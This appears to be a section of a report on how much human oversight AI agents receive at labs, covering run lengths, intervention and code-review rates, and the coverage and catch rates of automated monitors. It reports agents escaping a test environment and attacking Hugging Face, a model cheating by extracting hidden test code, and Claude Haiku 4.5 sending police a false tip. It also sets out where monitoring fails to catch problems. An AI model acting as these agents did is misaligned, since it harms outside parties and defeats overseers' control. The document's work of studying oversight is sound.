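An earlier study by Anthropic (2025), *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, counted actions instead of minutes. It compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The longest chain of actions without human input in each transcript averaged 9.8 actions in February and 21.2 in August. Over the same period, human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript, although the tasks became somewhat harder on Claude's five-point scale.

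More than half of the engineers and researchers in the accompanying survey said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, so longer chains didn't mean that staff had stopped checking. The number of actions is also a poor guide to time, because an action can be anything from reading a file in a second to starting a training job that lasts two days.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 customer sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The August 2025 figure of 21.2 measures the longest chain in a transcript, while the 10 is an average over all instructions, so the lower number doesn't mean that chains had become shorter.

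Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for people who knew the subject of their task well, compared with 5 for novices, and the knowledgeable users' sessions succeeded more often. A long stretch without contact can therefore mean that someone gave a good instruction, not that they lost interest. Claude also took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user kept control of how to carry out the work. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably includes many of the longest unattended runs.

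### More automatic approval, more interruptions

In the February 2026 study, new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve or reject each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also says that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and they may have watched some of those turns closely and others not at all.

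People seemed to be less involved in complex work. Anthropic also looked at customers who connect their own software to Claude, and estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so agents may run longest without human contact on the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

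Agents can shorten the time they run without human contact by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of all cases where Claude stopped, it offered a choice between approaches. Asking helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure. In the duplicates case, an agent that saw nothing wrong with taking text from the test folder would have had no reason to ask.

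### Task difficulty measured in human hours

METR also reports AI progress in hours, but its *time horizon* doesn't measure how long an agent works. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

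chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h were 12 hours and b were 1, the agent would have an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

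METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours might take an agent only two. Conversely, an agent might spend three days watching a training job, which a person may find easy. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that agents work alone for 12 hours, much less that it would be safe to let them.

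The horizon has also become hard to measure for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set contains few very long tasks and that the human completion times for some of them are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

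METR (2026) next tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

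Long horizons on METR's tasks also don't carry over directly to work inside companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for problems such as ambiguous requests, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

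Part of that difference arises because the people METR timed were unfamiliar with the projects. An expert who already knew the material might be up to ten times as fast. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work, which is plausible because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The exact ratios are less certain because the length of a real task is usually an estimate.

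### Parallel agents and subagents

A company can shorten its agents' runs while leaving more work unattended. Suppose an agent does a job alone in four hours. The next month it divides a larger job among 24 *subagents* (agents started by another agent), which each work for 30 minutes. Each run is one eighth as long, but the total work has tripled from 4 to 12 hours.

Faster models have a similar effect. Anthropic offers a mode in which Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast. If output speed were the only limit, a 45-minute turn would take 18 minutes, and the agent would make the same number of decisions with no more human contact.

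Agents can also work in sequence, each starting the next when it finishes, so 48 half-hour runs can continue for 24 hours without a person looking at any of them. To measure this, a company could time the whole chain and restart the clock only when a human makes contact. It would also need a rule for partial contact, such as when a researcher reads the main agent's summary of 24 subagents' work without seeing what each of them did.

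By OpenAI's measure, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours of agent activity as one workday. Until June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. At the August ratio, a researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which reports on an OpenAI update. Unlike the August figure, this one counts weekends. For people who work five days a week, it equals about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, which would leave at most seven and a half minutes of attention per agent-hour. The October and August figures are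 only roughly comparable because OpenAI may have averaged them differently. More than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

These totals include hours when someone was following the work, so they don't measure unattended time alone. But running for that many hours limits how closely anyone could have followed all of it.

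### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI found, using an AI classifier, that people had intervened in over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The classifier's results cover only tasks with a known outcome. The hours describe how difficult the tasks were, as in METR's measure, so they don't show how often people contacted the agents. The figure also counts a task with one intervention the same as a task with twenty, and leaves out failed tasks, where an intervention might have been most needed.

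In its November update, OpenAI also estimates the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise could come from researchers choosing tasks better.

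How often agents succeed alone depends greatly on the kind of work. They did so in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for systems that serve models to users. An average contact gap for the whole company would hide these differences. It might make sense to leave an agent alone for hours while it watches a training job, but to check it every few minutes while it sets one up. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix, so a company has to check some apparent successes before it relies on such a success rate.

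The acceptable gap also depends on what agents can do before anyone notices. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI restricted its own research in response. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

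During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the environments, tested them for weaknesses and extended its monitoring to more of the agents' activity. Broadly, it had paused because it could not yet rely on its controls to contain the agents. More frequent human contact would have helped only if the person checking could recognise the behaviour and stop every agent involved.

### Six days of work and two rejected papers

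An agent can work independently for days and still do poor research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* using *shadow evaluations*. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the result like a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

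For each of two research questions, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed in ways that could make a model unreliable. Nobody redirected the research, but the researchers list three interventions: they fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft.

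The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The work was highly independent as measured by run length and number of interventions. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow.

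Much of what went wrong happened early. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, without trying the other two it had considered. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small tests that couldn't reliably show whether the ideas worked. They finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent.

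The agents spent most of the extra days revising weak papers. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test closer supervision, but a person who checked in after five hours might have noticed the premature choice. One comment might not have been enough, since the agents had already ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore.

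The sample is small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the rejections don't establish what current agents can do. But they show that an agent can run for a long time with few interventions and still do bad research, even when it isn't cheating. The researchers read the logs and found no significant reward hacking, and if anything, the agents abandoned attractive claims too quickly.

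### Few interventions: reliable agents or inattentive people

Regulators of self-driving cars have faced a similar problem interpreting data. California required companies that tested the cars on public roads with a safety driver to report their *disengagements* every year. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving mode switches off because the technology failed, or when the driver takes over for safety. The companies also reported how far the cars had driven themselves, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement.

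A self-driving car could average many miles per disengagement because its software was good or because it was tested on quiet roads. The figure also depended on the safety driver, since a cautious driver who took over early made the car look worse than one who waited to see what would happen. Similarly, a company can lower its intervention rate by giving agents easier tasks, and a researcher who catches errors early raises it. A low rate is even harder to interpret for agents, because a safety driver watches the road from one car, whereas a researcher may be in a meeting while 16 agents run.

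For interventions that correct serious errors, the relationship is simple:

interventions = serious errors × share of errors that people notice

A fall in interventions can come from either factor. Suppose a team runs 100 tasks a year, with at most one serious error in each:

| Situation | Serious errors | Share noticed | Interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 |
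| This year, with more reliable agents | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| This year, with less attentive people | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |

The intervention rate falls from 15% to 4% in both hypothetical versions of this year, but the number of missed errors drops to 1 in one version and more than triples in the other. Real counts are harder to interpret because people step in for other reasons too. In Anthropic's February study, 32% of users' interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had received enough help to continue on their own.

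As with tasks graded AL4, having a second person read the full logs would help to tell the two versions apart. If that person read the logs of 30 tasks chosen at random from the 96 without an intervention, and could recognise the errors, they would expect to find about five serious errors if the people supervising were inattentive, and usually none if the agents were reliable. The team could reasonably let the contact gaps grow for that kind of task if the agents proved reliable, but should shorten the gaps or give each researcher fewer agents to supervise if people were missing errors.

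## Human review time per AI-produced change

A *human-review ratio* divides the amount of human review by AI output. Suppose a team merges 100 AI-produced changes a week and spends 50 hours reviewing them, or 30 minutes per change. A year later it merges 800 changes a week and spends 60 hours on review, or 4.5 minutes per change. The ratio has fallen by 85%, even though the team spends ten more hours a week on review. To keep it at 30 minutes, the team would need 400 hours of review a week, the full working time of ten people.

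### Choosing what to divide by

The team could also divide its review time by lines of code or by hours of agent work. Suppose that over the same year the average change grew from 100 lines to 200, and the agent time per change fell from two hours to one. Suppose also that people reviewed all the first 100 changes but only half of the later 800.

| Measure | First week | A year later | Difference |
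|---|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 50 hours | 60 hours | +20% |
| Review time per change | 30 minutes | 4.5 minutes | −85% |
| Review time per AI-written line | 18 seconds | 1.35 seconds | −93% |
| Review time per agent-hour | 15 minutes | 4.5 minutes | −70% |
| Changes merged without human review | 0% | 50% | +50 points |

Review time per change does not account for the size of each change. If an agent splits one job into ten small changes and the reviewer spends the same total time reviewing them, review time per change falls by 90%, even though the job gets as much attention as before.

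Dividing review time by the number of lines changed corrects for size but not for difficulty. A reviewer can skim 2,000 lines of sample data in a minute, while a change to one number in a training job's settings may need an hour. Wordy code also lowers the ratio because it uses more lines for the same content.

Review time per agent-hour includes runs that never lead to a change, which the other ratios miss. But it also depends on how fast the agents work. In the table, it falls less than the other ratios only because agents now finish each change in half the time.

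The share of changes merged without human review is the easiest of these measures to collect, because code platforms record who approved each change. But it counts all reviews equally. Chan and colleagues warn that some companies may count a quick glance as review and others only a detailed audit, which would make their figures hard to compare.

Platforms also don't record everything people read. A researcher may read an agent's code line by line and then submit it under her own name, and the platform will show no review unless a colleague adds one. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged open-source pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of those people probably checked the code themselves, so 79.0% is an upper limit on the share that nobody read.

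These averages can hide how a team distributes its review time. The 60 hours in the example could be nine minutes for each of the 400 reviewed changes, or six hours for each of the ten riskiest changes and nothing for the other 790. If a company published the ratio separately for different kinds of work, such as training code and internal web pages, readers could see which of these it had done.

### Recording the minutes

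Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks what researchers do on their computers, with an AI system sorting the on-screen activity into categories. One category is reviewing AI-generated code, analyses and summaries. Others are directing coding assistants and debugging their behaviour. The company would report the median and average share of time researchers spend on each.

To get review time per change, these shares must be converted into hours and divided by the number of changes. If 40 researchers each work 40 hours a week and spend 10% of that time reviewing AI output, they review for 160 hours. With 1,600 AI-produced changes that week, that is six minutes per change. If output doubles and the published share stays at 10%, review time falls to three minutes per change.

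Software that recognises code reviews from screen images can also capture private messages. Chan and colleagues expect employees to have privacy concerns, and say a detailed breakdown of activity could reveal a company's priorities or weaknesses to competitors. A company could reduce both problems by classifying the activity on each researcher's own machine, deleting the images immediately and reporting only totals for large teams. Even then, staff who know that the company counts review minutes could inflate the count by leaving a change open while they do something else.

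Mental effort is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that a researcher may spend less time on a task but think harder while reviewing the AI's work, and the software would record only the shorter time. It would also miss a researcher realising on the way home that the filtered model's score looks too good. Ten minutes of review is also worth more when the reviewer knows the training code.

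Many studies estimate review time from timestamps, because platforms already store them. But the time between a first review and a merge is mostly waiting. If a reviewer comments at 6 pm and spends two minutes approving the corrected version at 9 am the next day, the recorded time is 15 hours. Bodkin and colleagues suggest searching the logs of researchers' sessions with agents for evidence of how often and how long people inspected the output. This would capture reading that happens before anyone proposes a change, but nobody appears to have tried it at an AI company.

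### A company that doubled its output

No AI developer publishes its review time per change, so the best evidence on what happens to review when output grows comes from outside these companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. Developers could use commercial AI coding tools without a spending limit.

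The researchers had records of 196,212 changes and of when each developer used the AI tools. Because developers started at different times, they could compare each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to account for company-wide trends.

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that adopting the tools and continuing to use them multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come just from splitting the same work into smaller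 pieces.

The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half of all changes. Automated reviews, which the company expanded over the same period, took over much of the reviewing.

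These percentages understate the shift because the total number of changes grew so much. For every 100 changes at the start, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310 changes for every original 100, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as at the start. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. These figures are rough because the percentages and the growth in volume may not start from exactly the same months. But they fit the pattern of the hypothetical team, in which people review more in total while a growing amount of work goes unreviewed.

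This had little visible effect on the simplest signs of quality. The share of changes that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, which he and his colleagues call essentially flat. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers also didn't open a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that it can't rule out slower damage. The merge rate is a poor test of quality once reviewers become more lenient, because they accept more changes. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault, so the filter in the duplicates case would have counted as a merged change that nobody reversed. The company also wasn't an AI laboratory, and He and colleagues regard it as an unusually favourable place to introduce these tools,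 so the doubling is closer to an upper bound than to a typical result.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar loss of depth in the public repositories of AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted grew by a median of 183%. People continued to review about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for those changes, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. Measuring only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the decline for changes with no sign of AI use.

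Fewer comments per line could mean that reviewers read less carefully, but it could also mean that the code had fewer faults or more lines. The choice of unit also matters. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) counted comments per pull request and found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments than those from humans, even though agents' pull requests merged faster on average.

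Review coverage fell most clearly among a small group of heavy users. Bodkin and colleagues separately analyzed 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in one quarter, probably with automation. Human reviewers looked at about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by the end. In repositories that were active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so part of the overall decline came from the accounts shifting to different projects.

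### Review as the bottleneck

Anthropic explains its bottleneck in human code review with *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing: the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If agents cut the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours instead of ten, which is 3.3 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the two hours of review would limit the speedup to a factor of five. When writing takes one hour, review makes up two thirds of the total time, up from a fifth, so a manager who wants to go faster will try to shorten review next.

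The complaint is mildly reassuring about oversight, because review can only be a bottleneck if changes have to wait for it. If Anthropic reported next year that the bottleneck had gone away, readers would need to know whether the company had found more reviewers, made them faster or stopped requiring review.

At the company He and colleagues studied, the queue shrank because more changes bypassed careful review. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For changes on which a person had written comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the volume of changes grew.

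Remarks by two people at OpenAI suggest the same pressure exists inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that people were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models, and that he himself "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another person at OpenAI, who posts under the name roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's model read what another had produced. Neither remark shows how common this is, but they suggest that some researchers' review time per line is close to zero.

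### Reading speed and the errors people find

Software engineers studied the effect of reading speed on code review long before AI agents existed. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. The programmers followed a training method in which they reviewed their own work and logged their time and the defects they found. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after adjusting for differences in the programmers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews found more than half of the defects but still missed many.

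The hypothetical team read at this speed, 200 lines an hour, in its first week, when it spent 30 minutes on each 100-line change. A year later it spends nine minutes on each 200-line change that it reviews, or about 1,330 lines an hour, which is too fast for careful reading by the 2009 standard.

That standard may be too fast for agents' code. The programmers in the study had written the code themselves, so they already knew what it was supposed to do. Someone who reviews an agent's change has to work that out first. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which reviewers said that understanding the change was their main difficulty. Agents' mistakes may also look more plausible than people's.

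The standard is too slow for other code. Agents write many tests, comments and repetitive passages that a reviewer can safely read quickly, and they can answer questions about their code at any hour. The programs in the study were also short exercises, unlike changes to a large codebase that hundreds of people share.

Reading speed also matters only for errors in the code. For example, no reviewer could have found the leaked test questions by reading the filter more slowly.

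Other research supports the broader point that engagement matters as well as coverage. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and others, in which participation in code reviews predicted how many defects people found after release. This is a correlation, and teams that discuss changes at length may be better in other ways too.

Reviewing much faster than 200 lines an hour is a warning sign, but the figure shouldn't be a rule for AI research. A company whose staff approve important changes at several thousand lines an hour can't claim that they read them. A company could find its own limits by planting flaws and comparing the share that reviewers catch at different speeds.

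### A million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case in which AI produced code too fast for anyone to have read all of it. Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments, and suffered from recurring crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 he used a pre-release Claude model to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such errors. The translation took 11 days, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

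At times 64 agents worked in parallel, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person reading 200 lines an hour would need six and a half hours to read one minute of that output. The finished change added more than a million lines, which would take that person more than 5,000 hours to read, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

Sumner instead spent his time preparing the translation and monitoring the agents. Before the agents wrote any code, he talked to Claude for about three hours about how to translate typical Zig patterns into Rust, and turned the result into written rules. He read these rules himself, along with a table that agents had made of how long the program needs each piece of data in memory. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. During the full translation, he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and read their output for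 problems.

When Sumner found a problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, two minutes into the first full attempt, agents began disrupting one another's work with Git commands that set aside or discarded unsaved edits. He had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands, and the work resumed.

For the code itself he relied mainly on tests, with further Claude models reviewing each change. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, which are individual checks that the program behaves correctly. The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so he could run the same ones on the Rust version. The Rust compiler was another check, because it rejects many kinds of memory error as it turns the code into a working program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that nothing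 compiled after the first two days of translation, and that Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

Sumner doesn't give his total hours. If he supervised for eight hours a day, or 88 hours in all, the ratios would be:

| Unit | Amount | Human time per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Change | 1 | 88 hours |
| Commit | 6,502 | 49 seconds |
| Line added | About 1,000,000 | 0.3 seconds |

This would be among the most thoroughly supervised pieces of software anywhere if measured per change, but it had almost no human supervision per line. Neither measure describes it well. The per-line figure doesn't account for the three hours spent on the translation rules, which affected every file, or for the fact that reading a small part of the output could reveal a fault that the agents were repeating throughout. It also leaves out the years of human work in the test suite.

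The results so far look good, although most of the evidence comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model. He says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since a release on 17 June, that it starts 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it contained the new version. Sumner also says that since the merge the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review and added continuous automated testing with unusual inputs.

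Users haven't noticed any problems, but that is only weak evidence that there are none. The Zig version had to pass the same test suite, and it still had the crashes and leaks that made Sumner want to replace it. Rust's compiler should prevent many of these, but its guarantees don't fully apply to the parts of the new code marked "unsafe", which Sumner plans to reduce gradually.

Liu (2026) raised a different objection in May, before Sumner published his account. By his count, the new codebase had 6,755 commits that no human had fully read. He worried that if a strange bug appeared in six months, whoever had to fix it would face a system nobody had really understood. Sumner's approach partly reduces this risk, because he asked for a translation that stayed close to the original structure, so people who knew the Zig code should be able to navigate it. How well that works will be clear only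 when they have to fix something difficult.

The port was also unusually well suited to light review, because the old program defined what the new one should do and a million existing checks could show where they differed. Most AI research has no such reference or checks. In the duplicates case, nobody knew in advance what score the filtered model should reach, so no test could have flagged the result as wrong.

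## Automated checks that replace human review

A developer can cut human review and still check more of its agents' work, because software can read everything and pass only a small part to people. Suppose a team's agents produce 10,000 *transcripts* (records of what an agent did) a week, and people read 1,000 of them at random. A year later, the agents produce 100,000 a week, and an AI model reads them all and sends the 500 most suspicious to people. Suppose also that 1% of all transcripts contain a serious problem, 300 of the 500 suspicious ones do, and people recognise 80% of the problems in what they read.

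| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per week | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that people read | 10% | 0.5% |
| Share that people or software check | 10% | 100% |
| Serious problems | 100 | 1,000 |
| Problems that people catch | 8 (8%) | 240 (24%) |
| Problems that everyone misses | 92 | 760 |

People read half as many transcripts but catch thirty times as many problems. The number of missed problems still rises more than eightfold because the agents do ten times as much work. A human-review ratio would show only that the share of transcripts people read fell from 10% to 0.5%, so a company that relies on automated checks also needs to publish how well those checks work.

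### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Anthropic published such figures alongside its automation index. Raj and Mint report most of them, and Business Today adds the flag rate. These reports describe two systems. An online monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out and can block it. An offline monitor reviews activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

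| Measure | Definition | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agents' actions that a check examines | 100% on its most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents work at once |
| Delay | Time before the check happens | Usually seconds, and before the action takes effect |
| Block rate | Share of decisions that the check stops | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Flag rate | Share of transcripts that the check marks for further review | 1 to 2 per 1,000, or roughly 100,000 transcripts a week |
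| Escalation | Flagged transcripts that reach a person | About 50 a week |
| Catch rate | Share of real problems that the check finds | None |

The block rate of 1 in 47,000 decisions is hard to interpret without the catch rate, which is the share of harmful decisions that the monitor blocks. If 1 in 47,000 decisions was harmful and the monitor blocked exactly those, it worked perfectly. If 1 in 10,000 was harmful, the same block rate means the monitor caught at most 21% of them.

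The flag rate also depends on how sensitive the company makes the check. When Anthropic searched 481 million past transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, it marked 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is 1.9%, about ten to twenty times the routine flag rate. A company may reasonably accept more false alarms in a one-off search than in a daily system. Making the daily system more sensitive would raise its flag rate even if the agents' behaviour stayed the same.

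This search would have been impossible by hand. At five minutes per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 40 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 20,000 people.

### One transcript in a million

The share of transcripts that people see through the offline monitor can be estimated from the flag rate. If 100,000 flagged transcripts are 1 to 2 per 1,000 of the total, the monitor examined between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them:

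50 ÷ 50 million = 1 in 1 million

50 ÷ 100 million = 1 in 2 million

So people see about 0.00005% to 0.0001% of transcripts by this route, or fewer if the monitor examines only a sample of some kinds of activity.

The estimate is rough, and the published figures probably don't all cover the same activity. More than a billion decisions in August is about 230 million a week. Across 50 to 100 million transcripts, that would be two to five decisions per transcript, which is very few for agents that can work for hours. The transcripts may include other uses of Claude, or each may cover only a small piece of an agent's work.

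The count excludes human review that happens outside the offline monitor, such as a researcher reading her own agent's log, a colleague commenting on a proposed change or a manager approving a plan. One in a million is therefore a bad estimate of how much of the agents' work people see, but it does show that this monitoring system depends almost entirely on automated selection.

After the monitor flags 100,000 transcripts, a second automated review chooses the 50 or so with the highest priority. The other 99.95% of flagged transcripts don't reach a person this way. At five minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would take more than 8,000 hours a week, or about 200 full-time staff. That would be expensive but possible, whereas reading all 50 to 100 million transcripts would take at least 100,000 staff.

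The number may be about 50 because only that many cases are serious enough to need a person, or because the staff can't handle more. A week with twice as many serious cases should produce about 100 if seriousness determines the number, but if staffing is the limit, the number will stay the same however badly the agents behave. A company could show which explanation is right by publishing its rule for escalation and the number of cases that met the rule but had to wait.

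### Gaps in coverage and late discoveries

Anthropic's figure of 100% coverage applies only to its most-used internal platform. Agents that work elsewhere could have different checks or none.

A company can also be wrong about where its automated checks run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a check that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 to block dangerous biological and chemical requests. Until April 2026, the check did not run on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on the company's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations, so finding those conversations later meant going back to the raw transcripts.

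That check screened people's conversations rather than agents' research, but the same failure could happen to an agent monitor. A company can look for it by comparing the monitor's log with an independent record of agents' actions. If the computing cluster records a million actions and the monitor's log contains 960,000 of them, coverage is 96%, whatever the policy requires. Sending harmless test actions through every system that agents use would also show which systems lack a working check.

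Measuring delay requires similar care, because a check can run within seconds without alerting anyone to the problem. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on 18 July 2026, while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police department's systems treated the tip as spam. According to the department, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent.

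The tip may have come from a system that the August figures don't cover, but the delay that mattered to the police was the 72 days, which they called unacceptable. A company should therefore publish the time from an action to its discovery as well as the time to the first check. The discovery time will look too short at first because it can't include problems that nobody has found yet.

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

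The only published result close to a catch rate for automated code review is Anthropic's finding that a Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is good evidence for adding the automated reviewer, because those bugs had got past whatever checks the company used at the time.

The analysis is much weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, because it covers only bugs that people missed. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious bug, and people catch 80 of these bugs while the other 20 cause incidents. The automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the 20, or 7. How well it would do alone depends on how many of the 80 that people caught it would have caught too, which the analysis doesn't measure.

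| Automated reviewer's catch among the 80 | It catches alone | It and people catch together |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 47 | 87 |
| 60 | 67 | 87 |
| 73 | 80 | 87 |
| 80 | 87 | 87 |

In this example, the automated reviewer would have to catch 73 of the 80, or 91%, to match the people it replaced. Anthropic could measure its catch rate by running it on the uncorrected versions of old changes in which people found a bug.

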